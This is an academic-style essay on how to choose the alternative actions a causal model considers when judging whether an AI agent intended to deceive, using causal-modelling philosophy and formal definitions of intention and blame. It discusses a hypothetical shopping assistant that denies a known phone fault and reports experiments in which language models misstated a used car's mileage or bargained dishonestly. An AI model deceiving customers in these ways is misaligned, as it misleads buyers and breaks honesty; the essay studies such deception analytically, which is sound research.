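# Which alternative replies count when judging whether an AI agent intended to deceive

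## Why does a test of intention need a list of alternatives?

Deception differs from error in that the deceiver means to mislead. A seller who gives a wrong answer deceives the buyer if he does it to get the sale, but not if he is only repeating a mistake in his papers. Researchers cannot rely on an AI agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a task) to report its own motives, so they have looked for tests of intention that use its behaviour or a model of its choice. In these tests, the researcher treats some outcome of the act as certain from the start and asks whether the agent would then have had as much reason to do something else. The result depends on which alternatives are considered. A chess program's alternatives are its legal moves, but a language model, a program that produces text, has no such list, so the researcher has to draw one up.

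A shopping assistant that runs on a language model talks with customers and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, calls search, filter and ranking tools to query the shop's product databases. Suppose a customer asks such an assistant whether a certain phone has a known battery fault. The assistant retrieves a record that lists the fault but answers "No", and the customer buys the phone. The assistant has the information only in the sense that the record is part of the text from which the language model produced its answer. The prompts in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) create the same situation by giving an online shop's chatbot details of three vacuum cleaners, such as noise and battery life, that the customer cannot see.

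The phone is invented, but experimenters have recorded similar replies. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used 2019 car, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a fixed rule scored each reply against a record of the facts. The car had done 150,000 km, but the model gave the mileage as "just 90,000 km" and praised the figure. The rule scored this reply as false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports bargaining between language models over used cars. When only one side had the full information, the informed agents of all five models scored well below the midpoint of an honesty scale from 0 to 4. The paper takes this as a sign of systematic deception. That may be right, but scoring a reply as false or dishonest doesn't establish the motive behind it. The listing for Gemini's car also gave 90,000 km, so a seller who simply repeated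 the listing would have received the same score.

### Causal models and the but-for test

The tests of intention use structural causal models, which describe a situation by variables and equations. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, introduce them with a forest fire. There is a variable for lightning, one for an arsonist's match and one for the fire, and each takes the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The set of values that a variable may take is its range. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is

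Fire = max(Lightning, Match).

The equation runs in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Setting Match to 1 makes Fire equal to 1, but starting a fire some other way does not change Match. Factors outside the model, such as the arsonist's motives or the dryness of the wood, are *exogenous* variables, whose values the modeller takes as given.

The equations let us work out the results of interventions. An intervention forces a variable to one of its values, discards the equation that normally determines that variable, and leaves every other equation unchanged. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had kept the match in his pocket, we set Match to 0, leave Lightning as it was, and compute Fire again. If lightning struck that night, the forest still burns.

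A model of the phone sale needs variables for the record, the assistant's answer and the purchase. The answer is the *action variable*, whose values are the things the agent could do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using models in which the agent, rather than the modeller, supplies the equation for the action variable. The agent does this by following a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every input it may receive. The assistant's policy determines which answer it gives when the record lists a fault and which it gives when the record is clean.

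The modeller still has to give the action variable a range of values. *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald's introduction for philosophers, requires every range to have at least two values, which must exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities. An intervention can set a variable only to a value in its range. So if the range omits an act, any claim about what would have happened had the agent done it is undefined in the model, rather than false. Modellers often leave possibilities out despite the demand for exhaustive values (the forest-fire model has no value for an arsonist with a flamethrower), and McDonald treats what counts as exhaustive as an unsettled matter. The modeller therefore needs a separate rule for deciding which possibilities are serious enough to deserve a value.

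The need for an alternative already shows in the simplest test of causation. By the *but-for* test, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe as perhaps the most widely used one in the law of injuries, an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Did the assistant's "No" cause the purchase? "But for the 'No'" tells us what to take away and is silent on what to put in its place. Suppose this customer buys the phone unless someone tells her of a fault:

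- If the range is "No" and "Yes, it has a fault", the intervention sets the answer to "Yes, it has a fault". She does not buy, so the "No" caused the purchase.
- If the range is "No" and "I have no information on that", the intervention sets the answer to "I have no information on that". She buys all the same, so the "No" did not cause the purchase.

The reply and the customer are the same in both models. Only the second value of the action variable has changed.

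Halpern and Hitchcock make a related point with the example of a stuck door. A homeowner can open the door only with a solid push, so a variable with two values, solid push or not, is enough to model the door. If any push also trips a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for a normal push, which trips the alarm but doesn't open the door. When the homeowner pushes hard and the alarm goes off, the hard push made a difference compared with not pushing at all, but not compared with a normal push. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgements of causation are partly subjective. The world determines the equations once the variables are in place, but the modeller chooses the variables and their values and must be able to defend that choice, much as a lawyer would in court.

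The but-for test fails in some well-known cases. If lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, either one alone would have started the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The more refined definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use handles this case by checking whether the fire depends on the match when the lightning is set to 0, meaning no strike. This definition still requires some other value for the supposed cause, so it also needs a list of alternatives.

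### How a language model produces a reply

To list the alternatives to an assistant's reply, we need to know how the reply was produced. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the reply so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the reply. The two steps repeat until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

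The network first computes a score for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of a token = e^(score/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(score/τ) over all tokens).

The number τ is the *temperature*. Suppose only two tokens matter for the assistant's first word, "No" with a score of 4 and "Yes" with a score of 2. At temperature 1, "No" has a probability of 88% and "Yes" 12%. At temperature 0.5 the gap widens to 98% and 2%, and at temperature 2 it narrows to 73% and 27%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

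The softmax gives every token some chance, because e^(score/τ) is never exactly zero, so every string of tokens up to the maximum length also has some chance. Operators often exclude the unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. In the example above, with a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, "No" passes the threshold by itself, so the chance of the truthful "Yes" drops from 12% to zero, even though the network and its scores haven't changed. The shop doesn't always control these settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software gateway to many companies' models.

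Chatzi and colleagues describe this process as a causal model in which each token is a function of the probabilities at that step and a random noise term, which is an exogenous variable. If the prompt and the noise are both fixed, so is the reply, but the same prompt with different noise may lead to a different reply. In one sense, then, the assistant could have said something else, because the draw could have gone differently. It is far from obvious that this is the sense that matters for intention, since we don't usually credit people with an option just because a coin might have landed the other way.

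### Intended outcomes

Ward and colleagues start from the informal idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming to him anyway, Bob would no longer want to burn the garage, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were certain to be wrecked anyway, he would want to burn the garage just as much as before, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

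An example with invented numbers shows how the test uses an alternative. Suppose Bob values the payout at 10 and the garage at 2, and doesn't care about Alice's car. Burning the garage brings him 8, and the alternative, leaving it alone, brings 0. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would bring 10, which is at least as good as the 8 from burning it. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed instead, leaving the garage alone would still bring 0.

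Both comparisons rely on "leaving the garage alone", an option the example doesn't mention because readers assume it. Suppose instead that the only other act on the list is burning down Bob's house, at a loss of 50. Even with the payout guaranteed, that would leave him at −40, which is worse than 8, so by the same definition he did not intend to collect the insurance. That conclusion is implausible, and the problem seems to be that the list omits leaving the garage alone, which Bob could have done. We notice the omission easily because we know what people can do with garages. The formal definitions of intention make the list explicit as a *reference set* of alternatives, but someone still has to decide what goes in it.

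Often nobody knows what an agent values, so there are no payoffs to compare. For these cases, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which the experimenter fixes the outcome in advance and observes whether the agent changes what it does.

### The definition of deception

Intention is one part of deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate a definition that Francis Ward and three co-authors published in 2023. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

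1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
3. S does not believe that the proposition is true.

Belief is defined here by behavior, not by an inner state. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it has observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false. As in Bob's case, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. An agent can deceive with true statements and omissions as well as with lies. In the car-selling task of *The Point of No Return* (2026), where the seller knows the defects and the buyer probes for them, the deceptive act is often selective disclosure or an evasive reassurance. Plain errors do not count as deception.

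In the phone case, the proposition is that the phone has no known battery fault. The second condition holds because this proposition is false and the customer, who relies on the answer when buying the phone, accepts it.

Starace and colleagues would test the third condition by changing the inputs and observing whether the assistant's behaviour changes. But if the record were clean, "No" would be the correct answer, and the assistant would presumably give it. Because its answer to the customer is the same either way, we need some other behaviour to tell what it accepts. Suppose the shop's staff ask the same assistant which phones to inspect before dispatch. It lists this one, and would leave it off if the record were clean. The assistant then does operate as though the phone is faulty, so the third condition also holds.

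We still have to decide whether the assistant met the first condition by intentionally causing the purchase. Starace and colleagues judge an algorithm's intent by its design, and count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This suits a game character whose programmers built it to mislead players, but it helps less with the assistant, because the shop may have wanted only a useful product guide. We therefore need to compare what the assistant did with an alternative. If the alternative is to tell the customer about the fault, we can ask whether the assistant would still have had a reason to avoid doing so if the sale had been certain. If the only alternative is another wording of the denial, the comparison doesn't involve telling the truth.

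The list is hard to draw up for language models because their actions are often implicit in the strings they produce (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025, *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*). There are three obvious ways to list the assistant's alternatives. At the token level, the list contains every string of tokens the model can produce, so "No", "Nope" and a page of gibberish count as separate acts. At the answer level, it contains a few replies that differ in meaning, perhaps a denial, an admission and a refusal to say. At the policy level, it contains rules of behaviour that apply across customers and records, such as denying every fault or reporting every fault in the database. Each of these leaves open whether "Yes, it has a fault" belongs on the list.

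## What makes a possibility serious enough for a causal model?

Philosophers of causation decide what goes on such a list using the rule that a causal model should contain only serious possibilities. What the rule allows depends almost entirely on what "serious" means, and the philosophers who rely on it don't all use the word in the same way.

### Where the rule comes from

In *The Intransitivity of Causation* (2001), Hitchcock sets requirements for an appropriate causal model. The model must not imply anything false about what would have happened, and it must not treat two aspects of a single event as cause and effect. It should also leave out possibilities we consider "too remote". Hitchcock calls this last requirement pragmatic because it depends on what we are willing to take seriously.

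One of Hitchcock's examples shows why a causal model should include only serious possibilities. A terrorist plans to set off a bomb at noon by pushing a button with his right hand. Shortly before noon a dog bites that hand, so he pushes the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. Intuitively, the bite did not cause the explosion. A variable with two values, bite and no bite, gives this answer, because without the bite the terrorist would have used his right hand and the bomb would still have exploded. But if the variable has a third value, in which the dog mauls him so badly that he can't push the button at all, the bite counts as a cause, because the bomb would not have exploded if the dog had mauled him instead.

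Everything in the model with three values is true, including that a mauling would have prevented the explosion. So Hitchcock rejects the model only on the assumption that we don't take the mauling seriously. His argument for that assumption is a question to the reader: "did you consider this possibility before I mentioned it?"

Definitions like Hitchcock's count an event as a cause if *some* other value of its variable would have changed the outcome. Adding values to the range can therefore turn a non-cause into a cause, but never the reverse. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, gives the example of a doctor who gives a patient two doses of a medicine, when the patient would have recovered after one but not without any. Because the range includes giving none, these definitions count the two doses as a cause of the recovery. Fenton-Glynn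 proposes naming the contrast, the alternative that follows "rather than". Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not. This makes the causal claim precise, though we still have to decide which contrast interests us.

Hitchcock also applies the rule to combinations of values. A boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The fall did not save his life, since without it he would have been in no danger. But suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from his head. We can then hold this variable at its actual value, with the boulder there, and suppose that the boulder never fell. The hiker doesn't see it coming, so he doesn't duck and is killed. By this reasoning the fall did save his life. Hitchcock replies that a boulder getting to within a metre of someone's head without falling is "too far-fetched",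 though neither value is far-fetched by itself. If someone had hidden a boulder launcher in the hillside, he would take seriously both the combination and the claim that the fall saved the hiker.

Other philosophers have adopted versions of the rule. Fenton-Glynn finds it in Hitchcock's paper and in James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), where Woodward accepts that people's interests influence which possibilities they regard as serious. Woodward returns to the subject in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015), assuming that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. McDonald says the rule requires a model to represent only "serious, genuine, or relevant possibilities", and also attributes it to Fenton-Glynn's book *Causation* (2021), Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017) and Wysocki's *An event algebra for causal counterfactuals*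 (2023). Wysocki's paper opens with Eiffel thinking that his tower may collapse if it is any taller than 320 metres. Presumably he was not thinking of a tower that reaches the Moon, although that is one of infinitely many possible taller towers.

### Leaving nothing out, and leaving things out

McDonald describes the rule as controversial, but everyone in the field accepts *exhaustivity*, the requirement that a range cover every possibility. The two can conflict, as McDonald shows with the example of a variable for a bell pepper's colour. Its range might include every colour in the visible spectrum, or only the colours that bell peppers can have, which McDonald lists as purple, green, yellow, orange and red. If blue is possible in the broad sense, exhaustivity requires a value for it. But a blue pepper is hardly a serious possibility, so the other rule requires us to leave it out.

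We can remove the conflict by reading "possible" as "seriously possible" in both rules. A range is then exhaustive if it covers all the serious alternatives, as McDonald's statement of the rule suggests. This gives the modeller less freedom, because every serious possibility must go into the range and everything else must stay out. When modelling the shopping assistant that denied the phone's battery fault, we can't simplify the range to different wordings of "No" if telling the customer about the fault was a serious possibility. If it was not, including it would be just as much a mistake.

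What is possible also depends on what we hold fixed. In another of McDonald's examples, someone throws a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin before the station, so the train arrives either way. If there could only have been one train, the two tracks could not both have been occupied, and throwing the switch did not cause the arrival. If there could have been a second train, the model may use a separate variable for whether each track is occupied, and throwing the switch counts as a cause. Two trains are *logically* possible, but the model that allows only one matches common sense. McDonald calls a specification of what may vary a *modal profile*, and suggests that a model is accurate only relative to such a profile.

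### The Queen and the plants

The rule is best known for its use in dealing with omissions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), omissions are a problem for both the but-for test and counterfactual theories of causation, which start from the same idea. Suppose your neighbour promises to water your plants while you are on holiday, but she forgets and they die. The plants would have lived if she had watered them, so her failure caused their death. But they would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. By the same reasoning, the Queen's failure to water them caused their death, although she had nothing to do with them.

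A causal model doesn't help by itself. The equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire:

Plants live = max(Neighbour waters, Queen waters).

Neither woman acts, so the plants die. Setting either variable to 1 would save them. The two variables play the same role in the equation, so no definition of causation that uses only the equation can distinguish the Queen from the neighbour.

The serious-possibilities rule distinguishes the Queen from the neighbour by excluding the Queen's variable from the model. If her watering the plants is not a serious possibility, her variable can't take the value 1. It then has only one possible value, and a variable needs at least two. The neighbour's variable stays, so only the neighbour's failure to water the plants counts as a cause. "Problem solved", McDonald writes, and then asks what counts as serious. The rule is of little use without an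 answer, because if our only reason for excluding the Queen is that she obviously didn't kill the plants, we have assumed the conclusion we were using the model to reach.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Hitchcock's rule limits a variable's range of values, but Halpern and Hitchcock also give reasons to widen it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. The soldiers obey any superior officer, and when orders conflict they obey the highest-ranking officer. A modeller might give each officer a variable with two values, 1 for an order to march and 0 for no order. But then the officers can never give conflicting orders, so the model can't represent whom the soldiers obey when orders conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a third value, 2, for some other order. The soldiers then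 march if the major's variable is 1 and the sergeant's is 2, but not if the values are reversed.

The extra value changes the result of the but-for test. With the narrow range, the major's only alternative to giving the order is silence. The soldiers would still have marched on the sergeant's order, so the major's order fails the test. With the wide range, the major could have ordered something else, and the soldiers would not have marched, so the major's order passes. The sergeant's order still fails, because once the major orders the march, the soldiers march whatever the sergeant does.

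A causal model may need a value to describe how a system works even if that value was not a serious possibility on the occasion. If the two officers had agreed on the order beforehand, a conflict was never a serious possibility that day, but the model would still need the third value to describe how the soldiers respond to orders. Similarly, a researcher may need to include a truthful reply in the shopping assistant's range to represent how the customer would react to it, even if the assistant would never give that reply.

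The stuck door and its alarm showed that how many values a variable needs depends on the rest of the model. Halpern and Hitchcock add that values may carry hidden presuppositions. In their example, Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday, and the question is whether his birth caused his death. If a variable's only values are that he died then or that he went on living, neither covers the case where he was never born, so a model containing that variable cannot support the conclusion that his birth was a cause. Similarly, if the only values for the assistant are "denied the fault" and "admitted the fault", the model presupposes that the assistant answered and cannot represent silence.

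### Criteria of seriousness

The obvious proposal is to leave out very improbable possibilities. Halpern and Hitchcock include frequency among the factors that make a possibility normal, and cite an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about a Mr Jones who usually leaves work at 5:30, sometimes leaves early to run errands, and is in an accident. Whether a departure time was usual for him affected which alternatives they considered when they thought about what caused the accident. The proposal also excludes the possibility of the Queen turning up with a watering can, since there was practically no chance of that happening.

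The probability criterion gives the wrong result for the hiker. Hitchcock stipulates that the hiker is bound to duck if the boulder falls, so the probability of his standing still is zero. Yet we take that possibility seriously, which is why we think he was in danger. Hitchcock explains that the hiker's ducking depends on details that could easily have been different, such as which way he was looking. Bad habits are a bigger problem for the criterion. If your neighbour forgets nineteen promises out of twenty, it was improbable that she would water the plants, so the criterion excuses her because she is so unreliable. A researcher who applied it to deception would likewise excuse the most consistent liars.

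Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, defends the principle that an agent acts freely only if she could have acted otherwise. Applied to causal models, this suggests another proposal, that the serious alternatives to an act are the things the agent was able to do instead. The neighbour's unreliability then no longer excuses her, because she was able to water the plants, but the Queen was able to water them too. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a hospital doctor forgets to give his assigned patient, Billy, his medicine. In principle any of the 99 other doctors could have given it, but we don't say that all of them caused Billy to stay ill. Ability also can't tell us the alternatives to lightning, which might well not have struck but isn't able to do anything.

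A strict ability criterion may also exclude too many possibilities. Kaiserman points out that if the laws of nature are deterministic, then these laws and the initial state of the universe made it necessary that someone would make coffee this morning. It seems to follow that nobody is ever able to do otherwise. Kaiserman responds that the meaning of "could" depends on context, which restricts the possibilities we consider. In most conversations we ignore the initial state of the universe and ask whether there was any tea in the house. This account of "could" is plausible, but it makes ability less useful as a criterion, because we have to know which possibilities are relevant before we can say what the agent could have done.

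Norms do better with the hospital. Halpern and Hitchcock rank *worlds*, complete descriptions of what happens, by how abnormal they are:

- Rank 0: no doctor is responsible for Billy, and none treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor is responsible for Billy and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor is responsible for Billy, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor is responsible for Billy, and a different one treats him.

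When we look for causes, we may consider only worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one. The actual world here has rank 2, so we exclude any world with a higher rank. The world in which the responsible doctor treats Billy has rank 1, so that doctor's omission counts as a cause. Each world in which one of the other 99 doctors treats him has rank 3, so their omissions don't count. Similarly, the Queen's failure to water a stranger's plants is not a cause if the worlds in which she waters them have a higher rank than the actual one.

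Normality is a difficult criterion to apply because there are several kinds of norm. Besides frequency, Halpern and Hitchcock mention moral judgements, the policies of institutions, and the proper functioning of organs and machines. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Participants were more likely to call the professor's act a cause than the assistant's, though the two acts were otherwise alike. Norms of different kinds can also conflict. In a trade where every dealer lies about mileage, telling the truth is normal by moral standards but abnormal by frequency, so the criterion can't be applied until someone decides which norm counts.

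Halpern and Hitchcock worry that ranking worlds by normality gives the modeller too much freedom, because a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false. In one of their examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. To get this result, Halpern and Hitchcock need the world with poison and no antidote to be less normal than the actual world, which has antidote and no poison. But they give rank 1 to any world with just one of the two substances. The worlds tie, so we may consider the poisoning, and the antidote counts as a cause. Giving poison a higher, less normal rank than antidote is reasonable and fixes the example, but the verdict then depends on that one adjustment.

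Fenton-Glynn notes that Halpern has doubted whether definitions of causation need any restriction based on normality, as have Blanchard and Schaffer. Blanchard and Schaffer also accept the serious-possibilities rule, so they evidently distinguish abnormal possibilities from ones that aren't serious.

Norms can also lead people to overlook an alternative that someone has good reason to consider. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a seat belt that meets the legal standard but breaks under the extreme forces of a crash. Legally, the circumstances of the accident are to blame rather than the belt. But an engineer who wants to know whether a stronger belt would have saved the driver needs a model that includes that possibility.

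This suggests that seriousness depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is a traffic accident that a road engineer attributes to the road's design, an educator to poor driving lessons, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. They consider all four answers reasonable, and a causal model with suitable variables can accommodate each. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* has a more practical emphasis and justifies variable choices by the limits of available measurements, data and modelling techniques.

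A modeller's purpose may be partisan, however. If a shop wants to clear its assistant of deception, other wordings of "No" best serve that purpose as alternatives to the assistant's reply. Halpern and Hitchcock require a modeller to justify the model to opponents, but the purpose can't provide that justification when opponents object to the purpose itself. Practical limits are no more reliable as a basis for choosing alternatives, since your neighbour could have watered the plants whether or not anyone kept a record of her movements.

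A combination of ability and norms looks most promising for judging deception. We expect a seller to tell the truth about a known fault, and we blame him for lying only if he could have told the truth. This combination handles the cases of the neighbour, the Queen and the hospital, but applying it still requires judgement. Others may dispute that judgement, and they have little to examine if the modeller simply deletes values from the model.

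### Allowed interventions

One way to keep the judgement visible is to list the *allowed interventions* in the model, alongside the variables and their ranges. Peters and Halpern (2021) do this in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, taking the idea from earlier work. They describe allowed interventions intuitively as those that are "feasible or meaningful". The list determines which changes we may use when we test for causes, while the ranges stay as they are.

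Their definition of a cause has three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, some allowed intervention must give the cause's variable a different value, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values, after which the outcome may fail to occur. Third, no smaller part of the supposed cause may meet the first two conditions.

In the case of the plants, the Queen's variable keeps both its values, but we allow interventions only on the neighbour's variable. Setting that variable to 1 saves the plants, so the neighbour's failure counts as a cause. Setting the Queen's to 1 would also save them, but that intervention isn't allowed, so her failure doesn't count. Deleting her watering from the model would give the same verdict, but keeping it leaves the range exhaustive in the broad sense, and the same variables and equation will still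 work if the Queen does water the plants one day. Exhaustivity now applies to the range of values and seriousness to the list of allowed interventions, so the two rules no longer conflict.

The list of allowed interventions can also exclude a combination of interventions while allowing each one separately, which deleting a value cannot do. For the hiker, we can allow an intervention that stops the boulder from falling, and another that puts it a metre from his head, but not both together. If the boulder doesn't fall and we change nothing else, it never gets near him and he survives, so the fall did not save his life. Hitchcock reached this verdict by dropping the variable for the boulder's later position, but with the list we can keep that variable.

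Peters and Halpern use a shell game to show a further difference. A dollar lies under one of two shells. Suzy turns over one shell, the house turns over the other, and she wins the dollar if she picked the right one. If the model has one variable for each shell and one for the winnings, an ordinary equation can't determine the winnings, because both shells end up turned over whether she wins or loses. Peters and Halpern's generalised model instead assigns an outcome directly to each of the two interventions it allows, "Suzy turns over shell 1" and "Suzy turns over shell 2". An ordinary model can do the same with an extra variable for Suzy's choice. A variable's range of values specifies what states things can be in, but not what a person can do.

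The list of interventions has predecessors. According to Fenton-Glynn, Halpern and Judea Pearl added a set of allowable settings to their models in 2005 to exclude scenarios they considered "unreasonable" or "fanciful", and the normality rankings were a later attempt to make this more rigorous. A ranking allows degrees of abnormality, while the list only includes or excludes an intervention, which makes it cruder but easier to read and challenge.

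An ordinary structural model also makes the list of allowed interventions easy to check. The equations still give a result for an intervention that isn't on the list, so anyone can calculate what would have followed from it and see whether leaving it off changed the verdict. For the shopping assistant, the range of replies might contain a denial, an admission of the fault and a refusal to say, and the researcher states separately whether the admission is allowed. A critic who disagrees can change the list and rerun the test without changing the rest of the model. If the range left out the admission, the equations would give no result for it.

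The researcher still can't tell from this what to put on the list. "Feasible" suggests ability, which brings back the difficulties about the Queen and the 99 doctors, and "meaningful" would include almost anything we can describe.

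## Where do alternative actions enter the formal definitions of intention?

A definition of intention uses the list of alternatives to check whether another act would have been as good for the agent, whereas a definition of causation uses it to check whether another act would have changed the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed such a definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Ward and colleagues later revised it, and their version treats alternatives differently.

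Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a causal model and add a probability for each way the agent thinks the world might be. They also give each complete outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. They assume that the agent picks an act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### Intended acts

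Their Definition 4.1 separates intentional acts from accidents. An agent intended an act if:

1. the agent performed it;
2. the range of the action variable contains at least two acts;
3. no other act in the range has a higher expected utility.

The second condition excludes an epileptic's seizure, which has no alternative. The third compares the act with every other act in the range, so the result depends on which acts the modeller includes. For example, Bob burned his garage for the insurance. Burning it brought him 8, and leaving it alone would have brought him 0, so he burned it intentionally. If the range also includes a false claim for a stolen painting, which would have brought him 9, burning the garage is no longer the best act. By Definition 4.1, he then didn't burn it intentionally.

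One could reply that Bob, if he maximises utility, would have chosen the painting scheme had he known about it, but this requires the range to leave out anything he didn't think of. The definition also fits badly with agents that don't always choose the best available act, such as people and language models.

### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention, because we may blame people for harm they didn't intend. They first measure how much more likely the act made the harm, compared with one alternative:

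δ = max(0, probability of the harm given the act − probability of the harm given the alternative).

Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Pulling the lever is the better act, but only the sixth person benefits. For doing nothing, δ is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with respect to the sixth death and 0 with respect to the other five.

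The alternative may also be costly. If a man could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then δ is 1, but we don't usually blame him for Tom's death. The formula therefore reduces blame when the alternative costs more than the act:

blame relative to one alternative = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N.

The extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative has a lower cost. The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters. If pulling the lever costs 2 more than doing nothing and N is 10, the blame for the sixth death falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 8 ÷ 10 = 0.64.

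The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest of these figures over all the alternatives. Adding an alternative can therefore raise the degree but never lower it. A single act that would have prevented the harm with little sacrifice is enough for a high degree, however unlikely the agent was to choose it.

For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a different rule, which compares the act with a single default act, usually doing nothing. If someone does nothing and Tom lives, δ for Tom's survival is 1 because that person could have shot Tom, but nobody would praise them for that. When the default is doing nothing, they get no credit because they did the same as the default.

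Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, treats this measure of blame as a condition on the agent's beliefs. To be responsible for an outcome, the agent must have believed that some alternative act would have let it avoid responsibility. In one of the paper's examples, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are clearly responsible. If each was certain that the other would fire, holding fire would not have made the death less likely, so the formula gives both a degree of 0. Beckers requires agents to minimise the probability of the outcome and, if possible, also the probability of causing it. By the second requirement, not shooting was a better alternative for each assassin.

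### Intended outcomes and the reference set

An intentional act may have side effects, like the loss of Alice's car in Bob's fire. One test counts an outcome as a side effect if the agent would still have acted had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. This test fails when the agent has several reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, gains 50 from each death, and expects no punishment. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The test would therefore imply that he intended neither death.

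Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest group of outcomes that together gave the agent its reason. Under their Definition 4.4, an agent intends to affect an outcome, relative to a reference set of other acts, if the outcome belongs to a group for which two things are true:

- When we fix the whole group at the values the act would produce, the best act in the reference set is at least as good as the act itself.
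- When we fix only part of the group, or nothing, every act in the reference set is worse than the act itself.

In Louis's case the group consists of both deaths, because only when both are certain is there nothing left to gain from the bomb.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention compares an action with a reference set of alternatives. The obvious choice is every other possible action, which earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose a smaller set. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains that this set can contain a single action, often doing nothing. His *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies the reference set as an important difference between their definition and his own, though both require that the agent could have done something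 else.

One reason to use a smaller set of actions is that a long list takes longer to compute. Another is that people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects of them. The other reasons come from three numerical examples.

**The philanthropist.** Daniel can fund one of two programmes. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 in overhead. The first programme brings him 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0, so he chooses the first. Intuitively, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. But suppose the reference set contains the second programme as well as doing nothing:

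- With the 5 schools guaranteed, the second programme would bring 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which beats 8. The schools alone were therefore enough of a reason.
- With the 4 clinics guaranteed, the second programme would bring 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing would bring 4. Daniel would still choose the first programme.
- With both guaranteed, doing nothing would bring 9. But the pair isn't the smallest group, because the schools were enough.

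So Daniel intended to support only the schools. But if the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended to support both, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think he did. Guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5, guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth 4, and only guaranteeing both makes it worth 9.

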